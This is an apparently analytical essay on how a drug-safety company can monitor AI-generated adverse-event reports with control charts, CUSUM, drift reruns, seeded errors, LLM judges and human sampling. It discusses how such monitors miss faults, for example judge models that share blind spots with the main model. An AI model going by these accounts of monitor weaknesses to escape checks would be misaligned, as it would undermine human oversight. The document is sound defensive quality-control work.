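A control chart tracks the process itself. Staff plot the number of errors found in each period and investigate when it exceeds a limit that a stable process would rarely reach. Mood's theorem is about the unchecked remainder of a batch, while a chart is meant to show whether p has changed. Puntel therefore seems mistaken in thinking that the theorem counts against charts as much as against acceptance plans because both rely on samples. Barnett recommended a control chart for monitoring p and showed that sampling directly from the process works as well for this as sampling from lots.

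Suppose the company checks 75 random reports a week, roughly using up its monthly budget of 300, and 0.5% of reports normally contain a major or critical error. It finds 0.375 errors a week on average. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 2.2 errors, so three errors in one week raise an alarm. At the normal error rate, a false alarm occurs about once in 155 weeks. If the rate rises to 2%, the alarm takes 5.3 weeks on average, and there is a 12% chance of no alarm in the first ten weeks.

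The chart is slow because it treats each week separately. Two errors a week for a month would be strong evidence of a change, but no single week would reach the limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive weeks. Staff start with a score of zero, and each week they add the number of errors found and subtract one. If the result is negative, they reset it to zero. With weekly counts of 0, 2, 1 and 2, the score goes 0, 1, 1, 2. If the alarm is set at two, it goes off in the fourth week, although no week had three errors.

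The table compares four rules. The delay is the average number of weeks from the rise in the rate to the alarm, if the score is zero when the rate rises.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise from 0.5% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors in one week | 18 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Three errors in one week | 155 weeks | 5.3 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches two | 107 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
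| CUSUM reaches three | 614 weeks | 5.7 weeks |

The CUSUM with an alarm level of three takes only slightly longer to detect the rise than the weekly limit of three errors, but gives a quarter as many false alarms. An alarm level of two is probably better for the company, because it shortens the delay by a week and a half and one false alarm every two years is easy to tolerate. About 177 wrong reports still go out during the 3.8-week delay, and by then the 15-day deadline has passed for many of the serious ones. All of these rules would take far longer to detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.7%, so they wouldn't be much use for a change that small.

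For still rarer errors, most weekly counts are zero, so staff can instead count the error-free checks between errors. Suppose missed deaths normally occur in 0.1% of reports. The average gap is then 1,000 checks, or about 13 weeks. If staff raise an alarm whenever two errors fall within 50 checks, they will have a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate jumped to 2%, the alarm would come after about 130 checks, or less than two weeks, but the method works this well only because the jump is twentyfold.

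### A new version that breaks one language

Charts suit faults that affect reports of every kind, but a software update can also damage one small group of reports and leave the rest unchanged. In an invented example, 200 of a month's 10,000 reports are in Czech. A new software version garbles half of these and handles all other reports as before, so 100 reports, or 1% of the total, have a new fault.

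A simple random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of the 100. More often it includes two, three or four of them, but staff may not recognise the pattern. If the software already made errors in about 1% of reports, the sample would contain about six errors instead of three, and a difference of that size is common by chance. To recognise the pattern, staff would have to notice that half of the errors were in Czech reports.

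If staff instead check 30 Czech reports, the chance of missing the fault is 0.5^30, which is less than one in a billion. They need far fewer than 30 to find it, since five reports give a 97% chance and ten give 99.9%. The remaining reports would help to show how much of the group is affected and what the errors have in common.

Whenever an AI system is modified, CIOMS advises directing human oversight at the change and says that "change-specific samples should be prioritised". If someone has reworded the instructions about dates, staff should check reports with ambiguous dates. If MedDRA has changed, they should check reports that use new or altered terms.

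The advice is harder to follow when the company doesn't know what a vendor has changed. The company could then divide the reports into 30 groups by language, source and product, and check ten from each. Ten checks would find the fault 99.9% of the time if half of the reports in a group were faulty, 89% of the time if 20% were, and 40% of the time if only 5% were. The groups also have to match the fault. If the new version failed only on emails with two patients, and no group was based on the number of patients, these samples would be no better than random ones.

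Before the company switches to a new version, it can run that version on last month's source documents, including all 200 in Czech, and compare the records with those the current version produced. Staff then read the records that differ, so they can catch errors before a faulty report reaches a regulator.

A vendor might also alter a hosted model without telling its customers. CIOMS lists model drift as one reason an initially robust system may start to underperform, but doesn't estimate how often this happens. One inexpensive safeguard is to run the same 200 old source documents through the software every week and automatically compare the seriousness category and coded terms with the previous week's. Since generative models can give different outputs for the same input, the company first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If four of the 200 records normally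 differ and one week 25 do, somebody has probably changed the system.

Such a test can't show whether the new outputs are better or worse, so staff still have to read them. It also can't detect changes in the incoming reports, such as a new product or reporting form, because its documents never change. The random checks have to catch those changes.

### Evidence for reducing the checks

CIOMS expects oversight to be most intensive just after deployment, with people reviewing a high percentage of the outputs. As confidence grows, a company may consider gradually reducing how often people check, how many samples they take or how closely they examine each one. It should base the decision on indicators defined in advance and on experts' review of sample outputs. CIOMS also wants the company to document its criteria for tightening and reducing quality control, but gives no numbers for them.

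The invented company might require 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of reports contain a major or critical error. It could meet this condition by finding no such errors in 299 checks, at most one in 473, at most two in 628 or at most three in 773. The company has to choose one of these tests before it starts, because continuing to check until it met any one of them would give poor software several chances to pass. The test with 773 checks takes about ten weeks. Software with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass it about 93% of the time, and software with a rate of 0.5% only 46% of the time, although both rates are below the 1% limit.

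All the checks in the test should come from one version of the software. If the vendor releases a new model every two months, the company will never complete a ten-week test, so it arguably has no basis for reducing checks. The average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If web forms make up 70% of the reports, the company could pass the test while its scans had an error rate of 4%, so it should reduce checks separately for each stratum.

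A low error rate is still not enough to justify reduced checking, because the checks also protect against future faults. Suppose the company cuts its random checks from 75 to 25 a week and updates its CUSUM after every 75 checks, which now takes three weeks. The average delay in detecting a rise in the error rate to 2% grows from 3.8 weeks to 11.5. About 265 more reports would go out with errors caused by the fault, at a cost of about $265,000 if each error costs $1,000.

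The cut saves 2,600 checks a year, worth $39,000, but leaves about 13 ordinary errors uncorrected, which reduces the net saving to about $26,000. It therefore pays only if such a fault occurs less than about once in ten years. These costs are invented, and a company whose errors cost less would get a different answer. But the calculation shows that a company needs to know how often its software goes wrong as well as how accurate it is now, and ten good weeks provide almost no evidence of how often faults occur.

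Two changes would make a reduction safer. The first is to set up the change-specific samples and the weekly rerun of old documents beforehand, because they should catch many of the faults that random checks would otherwise have to find. The second is to shorten each check and keep the same number of checks. If staff looked only at seriousness, medicines, reactions and dates, a check might take seven minutes instead of 20, and the 75 weekly checks would take about nine hours instead of 25. This would save about as much time as cutting the sample to 25 reports, without delaying the detection of faults in those fields. The shorter checks would miss errors in the narrative, so some checks should remain complete.

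### Restoring the checks

Restoring checks should require much less evidence than reducing them, because a mistaken reduction can hide a fault for months, while a mistaken increase wastes some staff time. The switching rules in the acceptance standards respond to failed lots. For AI, the company also needs triggers that don't depend on errors appearing in a sample. The rules below are invented, except for the full review after a failure, which follows CIOMS.

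| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or dictionary version | Change-specific samples, then the original number of checks until the new version passes the same test |
| Unexplained change in the weekly rerun | Treat it as a new version |
| New product, language or type of source | At least 30 checks of that group |
| CUSUM alarm | Original number of checks while staff look for the cause |
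| A missed death or other critical error | Full review of similar reports until staff understand and fix the cause |

CIOMS allows the increased or full review to continue indefinitely, or until performance is back within the acceptance criteria. It also mentions retraining the model on recent or difficult examples, and taking the system out of use if other remedies don't work or cost too much. The company should decide in advance what counts as recovery. After a fix to the Czech fault, for example, five clean reports would be weak evidence, because there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing them even if 20% of Czech reports were still wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% were still wrong, staff would need 59 clean reports, or about nine days' worth.

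Restoring full review also takes people, and the invented company would need about 33 times its present checking hours. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the size and experience of the pharmacovigilance workforce, which would make a return to human review harder the longer automation succeeds. CIOMS advises companies to include AI components in their business continuity plans, especially those used in critical processes. The invented company's plan would have to specify where the extra reviewers would come from and which reports they would read first.

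## Errors made by human and automated checkers

Most of the calculations so far assume that staff notice every error in the reports they check and never record one that isn't there. In practice, checkers miss some errors and raise some false alarms, marking correct reports as wrong. Reviewer sensitivity, the share of real errors that a checker notices, may well be lowest for the rarest errors, which include some of the most harmful ones.

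### Why people miss rare errors

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers whether there was a tool in displays that imitated X-rayed luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect. In another test, observers missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones.

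A much larger set of results comes from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of the "ultra-rare" ones, in data from about 200 million trials. They seemed to adjust their search to how often each item appeared. The same effect would be a problem in checking case reports, because a reviewer who finds a small mistake in every fifth record still gets hardly any practice at finding a missed death.

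CIOMS warns of the same effect in checks on high-performing AI, and cites a 2008 study by Rich, Kunar and colleagues, which found that the effect persisted even in feature search, an easier task in which the target differs from everything around it in one respect, such as colour. Training doesn't remove the effect either. The trade article *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common.

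There are several explanations for why people miss rare targets, and they may all be partly right. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections, which suggests that people give up the search sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, after testing 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. In some experiments, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, observers miss targets simply because they get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button.

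No experiment seems to have measured the effect in people who check case reports, so how far it applies to them is a matter of judgement. Like a mammogram, a record stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. But observers in some of these experiments took about three seconds to decide that a target was absent, while a reviewer might spend 20 minutes working through a record field by field. A checklist that makes the reviewer find each date in the source should prevent some of the early stopping, but it would help less with omissions. The company should expect some loss of sensitivity for rare errors, but it would be wrong to use the 30% or 52% in its own calculations as if they had been measured in its staff.

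### Accepting what the software wrote

Reviewers who check AI-processed records see the software's answer before forming their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept the software's answer despite evidence against it. A search found no experiments on this bias in pharmacovigilance, and the clearest figures come from radiology.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

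Those very large differences combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separates the two by comparing people's answers before and after they saw an AI system's opinion of an X-ray image. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

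It isn't clear which result is closer to case processing. The radiologists had to make a difficult judgement with nothing to look up, whereas a reviewer can find a dose in the source document, so the smaller effect seems more plausible for facts. Seriousness and coding involve more judgement, so the larger effect is a reasonable worry there. The suggestions in the mammogram experiment were also wrong 30% of the time after the first ten. A reviewer whose software makes a serious mistake in one report in 100 has far better reason to trust it, and so may be less inclined to check.

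Telling staff to be careful is unlikely to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Missing facts may be a particular problem, since *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* notes that omissions in AI output are harder to detect than visible errors.

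People can also trust software too little. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes "algorithmic aversion", in which users who have seen a system make mistakes reject its output even when it outperforms people. When checking a sample of case reports, such users would raise false alarms by marking correct output as wrong. CIOMS wants staff to feel free to challenge the software, but also to accept that an unexpected output may be correct.

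### What imperfect checking does to the figures

If a share p of reports contains an error and reviewers notice a share s of those errors, each check has a chance of s × p of finding one. The earlier formula for sample size then becomes ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − s × p). If 1% of reports contain an error, a reviewer who notices 80% of errors needs 373 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 299 for a reviewer who notices every error.

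| Reviewer sensitivity | Checks for a 95% chance of recording an error present in 1% of reports | Upper 95% bound after 300 checks with no error recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 48% | 623 | 2.1% |

The last two rows use the miss rates of 30% and 52% from the luggage experiments for illustration. At a sensitivity of 48%, the invented company would need almost 21 months of checks, instead of ten, to have a 95% chance of recording an error that occurs in 0.1% of reports. The formula also assumes that every instance of the error is equally easy to notice. If reviewers don't know that a certain outcome code means death, their sensitivity to misuse of that code is zero, whatever the sample size.

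False alarms push the recorded error rate up. If reviewers wrongly mark a share f of the correct reports, the recorded rate is

recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If software makes errors in 0.5% of reports, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors but also wrongly flag 1% of correct reports, they will record errors in about 1.4% of reports (0.4% real errors plus 0.995% false alarms). The company would estimate an error rate nearly three times the true one, even though its reviewers miss a fifth of the real errors. About 71% of the recorded errors would be false alarms.

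The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, reverses the calculation:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In this example, the corrected rate is (1.395% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 0.5%, which matches the true rate. In practice the recorded rate comes from a sample, so the corrected rate can be far from the true one. If staff record seven errors in 300 reports, the corrected rate is 1.7%. If they record two, it is −0.4%, which is impossible. At these rates, the corrected rate is negative in about 21% of months. Its standard error is 0.86 percentage points, which is larger than the true rate itself.

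The corrected rate also depends heavily on f, the rate of false alarms on correct reports. Suppose f is 1.5%, but the company believes it is 1%. The corrected rate would average 1.1%, more than double the true rate. Measuring f well enough to avoid this would take thousands of checks on reports already known to be correct. At a true error rate of 10%, the same mistake would matter little, giving a corrected rate of 10.6%.

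When errors are rare, a much easier way to deal with false alarms is to have a second person check every recorded error. The reviewers in the example record about four errors a month, so the second person can check all four and discard the false ones. The company then divides the confirmed error rate by the sensitivity, and the standard error falls to about 0.46 points, close to the 0.41 for a perfect reviewer. The company still needs to improve or measure the reviewers' sensitivity.

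### Re-entry, second reviewers and seeded errors

Blind re-entry deals most directly with automation bias, because the checker doesn't see the software's record. The checker makes a new record from the source document, and a program compares the two records. Omissions stand out because the checker's record contains the missing fact. The method is slow, and the checker is wrong in some of the disagreements. It suits dates, doses and medicines better than coding, where even trained people often choose different terms. The company could also limit it to a few critical fields.

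In double review, two people check the same record separately. If each notices 80% of errors and they miss errors independently, together they notice 96%. However, they can check only half as many records in the same time, as the next table shows. The table is based on 100 hours of checking a month, 20 minutes per review, 40 minutes per re-entry and a sensitivity of 95% for re-entry. All of these figures are invented.

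| Method | Reports checked | Share of errors noticed | Errors found if 1% of reports are wrong | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | 80% | 2.4 | 91% |
| Two independent reviewers | 150 | 96% | 1.4 | 76% |
| Blind re-entry | 150 | 95% | 1.4 | 76% |
| One reviewer, with 20 seeded records | 280 | 80% | 2.2 | 89% |

Assigning one reviewer to each report finds the most errors in the available hours, unless reviewers' sensitivity is very low. A second reviewer makes more sense where the company wants every record to be right, as with the reported deaths, which it checks in full.

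The 96% is also optimistic because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If four errors in five are obvious and neither reviewer can spot the fifth, two reviewers find 80%, the same as one. The experimental evidence on double reading is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the low prevalence effect and another in which it didn't.

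Comparing two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors are left. Suppose one reviewer finds 16 errors in a set of reports, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. The first reviewer's 16 errors would then be 80% of a total of about 20. Together the two found 19, so about one is left. Like the earlier estimate of recall from two models, this estimate is too favourable if both reviewers miss the same hard cases.

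Adjudication, in which a third person settles disagreements between two reviewers, improves decisions about errors that at least one reviewer noticed. It does not catch errors that both missed, because they produce no disagreement to settle.

Seeding measures sensitivity directly. The company could take 20 old records that it knows to be correct, put one error in each and mix them with the month's sample. If reviewers find 16 of the errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80%. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so the company would have to pool several months of results to narrow it. If reviewers found 80 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would run from 71% to 87%.

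Airports already use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious guns or explosives to X-ray images of travellers' bags. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require it, and screeners get immediate feedback when they spot a fictitious item. It has mainly been used to train staff and monitor their performance, but Becker and colleagues tested whether such "probes" also help people find real targets.

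In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. They found more of the real targets when 50 probes (extra displays with a known target and feedback) were added, and false alarms did not increase. In the second, 160 students looked for two targets, T and O. When all the probes contained the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people, who found 75.6% of real targets with probes and 68.0% without. The probes drew their eyes towards shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often, but did not lead them to inspect more of the display.

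For case reports, this suggests seeding the kinds of error the company most wants to find. Seeding twenty wrong dates a month might make reviewers better at noticing wrong dates without helping them notice missed deaths. The students were looking at letters, so this is only a suggestion, but it takes little effort to follow. Some of the seeded errors should be omissions, since altered facts are easier to create and probably easier to notice.

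The problem has proved hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though they also raised false alarms. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets gave no better sensitivity than double screening.

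Sensitivity measured with seeded errors applies only to similar errors, and reviewers may work harder if they know errors are being seeded. The company should therefore seed continuously, not in one test month. It must also exclude the seeded errors from its error rate and keep the altered records out of the live database, because sending a false case to a regulator would be worse than most of the errors that seeding helps find. CIOMS suggests using simulated errors in a training environment to counter complacency, which avoids that danger but measures only how reviewers behave in training.

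### Rule checks and GSK's guardrails

Automated checks can cover all 10,000 reports instead of a sample, so they won't miss a detectable error just because it is rare. The simplest checks are rules that flag any record in which the reaction begins before the first dose, the patient has died but the outcome is "recovering", or the narrative mentions a hospital stay but the case is marked non-serious. In the earlier example of the misread date, the first rule would have caught the faint recorded 13 days before the first tablet, but it would have missed a faint recorded two days late.

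Rules of this kind test whether a record is consistent, so they can miss errors in a consistent record. They can also flag a record that accurately copies an inconsistent source. A person has to open the source to tell whether the inconsistency was already there or was introduced in processing.

Hakim, Painter and colleagues built more ambitious checks on case reports from the drug company GSK, which paid for the work. Their paper, *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, came out in 2024, and a later version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025. They trained a language model, mt5-xl, to turn Japanese reports, including their structured fields, into English narratives, using 131,037 case reports in four languages and general translation examples.

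The evaluation used 210 Japanese cases, spread across product types and 20 years, with priority for serious ones. Two drug safety experts reviewed each narrative independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Reviewers judged only 35% of the cases clinically accurate. About 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information, and either 66% or 71% had a wrong or missing reaction or outcome (the paper's text and its table of results differ). The model was small and is now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current software, but the narratives contained many errors for the guardrails to catch.

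The first guardrail screens incoming documents. It converts each one into a list of numbers representing its content and measures the distance to the nearest case reports in the training data. A large distance suggests that the document isn't a case report, and the system can discard it or ask a person to look at it. Hakim and colleagues tested the guardrail on sample reports and 25 unsuitable documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. A randomly chosen unsuitable document has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine report about 80% of the time.

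That is useful for sorting but too weak for automatic rejection. A document that merely looks like a case report can pass, and a genuine report of something new may be rejected because it resembles nothing in the training data. Early reports of practolol's syndrome might have been rejected for this reason. Sending documents that are unlike the training data to a person avoids such rejections.

The second guardrail checks for drug names that appear in only the source or only the narrative. It uses GSK's drug dictionary, which links brand names with generic ones, and stops the record if a name has no match. Hakim and colleagues treat an invented drug name as a "never event", a hospital safety term for a mistake that should be wholly preventable. In 20 randomly selected cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that reviewers had identified as invented.

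A perfect result on 20 cases can't support a claim that the guardrail "never" misses an invented name. Even if each case had contained one, the upper 95% bound on the share missed would be 14%. The guardrail also has known gaps. It doesn't recognise a misspelt name, and it passes a record in which the same drug appears once correctly and once misspelt. Because it compares only names, it also passes a narrative that gives the wrong dose, or one that attributes the reaction to the wrong drug when the source mentions both an antibiotic and a painkiller.

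The guardrail does the same for reactions, using MedDRA terms, but with many more false alarms. Even when it compared the sources with the existing human translations, it left a high share of the reactions unmatched in many cases. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because reaction terms contain so many ordinary words. The human translations were imperfect, so some of the mismatches may have been real errors.

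The third guardrail highlights the words about which the model was least certain, to direct reviewers to doubtful passages. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model gives many possible next words similar probabilities. However, average entropy was higher in the cases that reviewers judged accurate. Hakim and colleagues think the model may have been overconfident where it was wrong, and they say this needs more investigation. A company that chose the reports with the highest average entropy for review could end up reading its more accurate ones. It remains unclear whether highlighting single words helps, since the paper illustrates that with only one example.

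The name check is the most convincing of the three because it compares two texts by a fixed rule and doesn't rely on the model to evaluate its own output. However, it only detects errors in names. A company could add similar rules for doses, dates and words such as "died", and each would cover one more kind of error.

### Language models as judges

A second language model can check things that no rule covers. The company gives it the source document and the finished record and asks it to list any errors. It could recognise that "we lost Dad in March" describes a death. CIOMS accepts this kind of arrangement, which it calls AI-assisted human oversight. The difficulty, as in the earlier comparison of two models, is that both models can make the same mistakes.

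Suppose the software gets 100 reports wrong in a month, and the judge detects 80% of ordinary errors. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, 20 wrong reports get through. Now suppose 30 of the 100 come from a weakness both models share, such as ignoring the end of long emails, and the judge detects only three of those. It detects 56 of the other 70, so 41 wrong reports get through and its real sensitivity is 59%.

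Seeded errors could easily hide this. If staff test the judge by changing doses and dates at random, they produce mistakes that neither model is prone to make, and the judge may well find 80% of them. A fair test needs errors that the software made and that people found in random samples. The invented company finds perhaps three of these a month, so it should keep every one.

Using a model from another vendor should reduce the overlap, though two vendors may have trained their models on much of the same text. Giving the judge the original document also helps, because if both models read the same faulty transcription of a handwritten form, the judge will only confirm that the record matches the transcription. In blind re-entry by machine, the second model produces its own record from the source without seeing the first model's record, so it can't accept that record just because it looks plausible.

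The automated judge is also an AI system, so it needs the same checks after an update as the main software. Its error count can be treated as an error rate only after someone has compared its findings with those of human reviewers.

### Correcting an automated checker with a human sample

A random human sample provides that comparison. Suppose a judge flags 4% of the month's 10,000 reports. Staff also check a random 300 without seeing the flags. The judge had flagged nine of these, or 3%, and people find errors in five, or 1.67%. In the sample, the judge therefore overcounted by four reports in 300, or 1.33 percentage points. Subtracting this from its rate for the whole month gives the corrected estimate:

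4% + (5 − 9)/300 = 2.67%

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's output on all the data and a smaller sample checked by people to remove the model's bias. If the sample is random and the people are right, the estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the judge is.

Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual reports. Suppose the judge had flagged three of the five real errors. It then missed two and raised six false alarms, so it was wrong about eight reports. The standard error is

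√[(8/300 − (4/300)²) ÷ 300] = 0.94 percentage points

and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 4.5%. The human sample alone gives 1.67% with a standard error of 0.74 points. Adding the judge has made the estimate less precise, because its mistakes contribute more noise than its flags remove. If it had flagged all five errors and raised four false alarms, the standard error would have been 0.66 points, a small improvement.

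A less wasteful calculation treats flagged and unflagged reports as separate groups. In the first case, three of the nine flagged reports were wrong, which suggests about 133 errors among the 400 flagged that month. Two of the 291 unflagged reports were wrong, which suggests about 66 errors among the other 9,600. The estimated total is 199 errors, or 1.99% of all reports, with a standard error of 0.78 points. The difference from 2.67% is well within the uncertainty of either figure. As with confidence limits, the company should choose its method in advance.

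The judge is much more valuable if staff also use its flags to choose which reports to check. In two-phase sampling, the first phase is a cheap check of every report, which sorts the reports into groups. The second is an expensive check of a sample drawn from those groups at different rates. Suppose the 133 and 66 are the true numbers, and staff check random samples of 60 flagged and 240 unflagged reports. Each error they find in the flagged sample then represents 400/60, or about 6.7, wrong reports, and each error in the unflagged sample represents 40.

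| Use of 300 human checks | Errors staff expect to find | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no judge | 6 | 0.81 points |
| 60 flagged and 240 unflagged reports | 22 | 0.57 points |

A simple random sample would need about 600 checks to be as precise. The earlier risk-based designs mostly found more errors but were less precise. With a good judge, the company can find more errors without losing precision, because the 4% of reports that the judge picks out contain two-thirds of the errors.

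The estimate is still least reliable for unflagged reports. In about 19% of months, the 240 checks of these reports find no error, so the estimate includes only errors in reports the judge flagged. Moving those checks to flagged reports, where one in three is wrong, would find more errors but leave the unflagged group without the minimum random sample that every group needs.

All these estimates treat the reviewers as correct. If reviewers notice only 80% of errors and raise no false alarms, the corrected estimate of 2.67% should be about 3.3%. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged reports in mixed order, without the labels. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to accept the judge's flags and hurry through the unflagged ones. They may also miss a smaller share of errors in the mixed sample, because people tend to miss less when errors are more common, and about 7% of these reports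 will contain an error, compared with 2% in a simple random sample. This benefit may not extend to a kind of error that the judge never flags, which would be as rare in the mixed sample as in a simple random sample.
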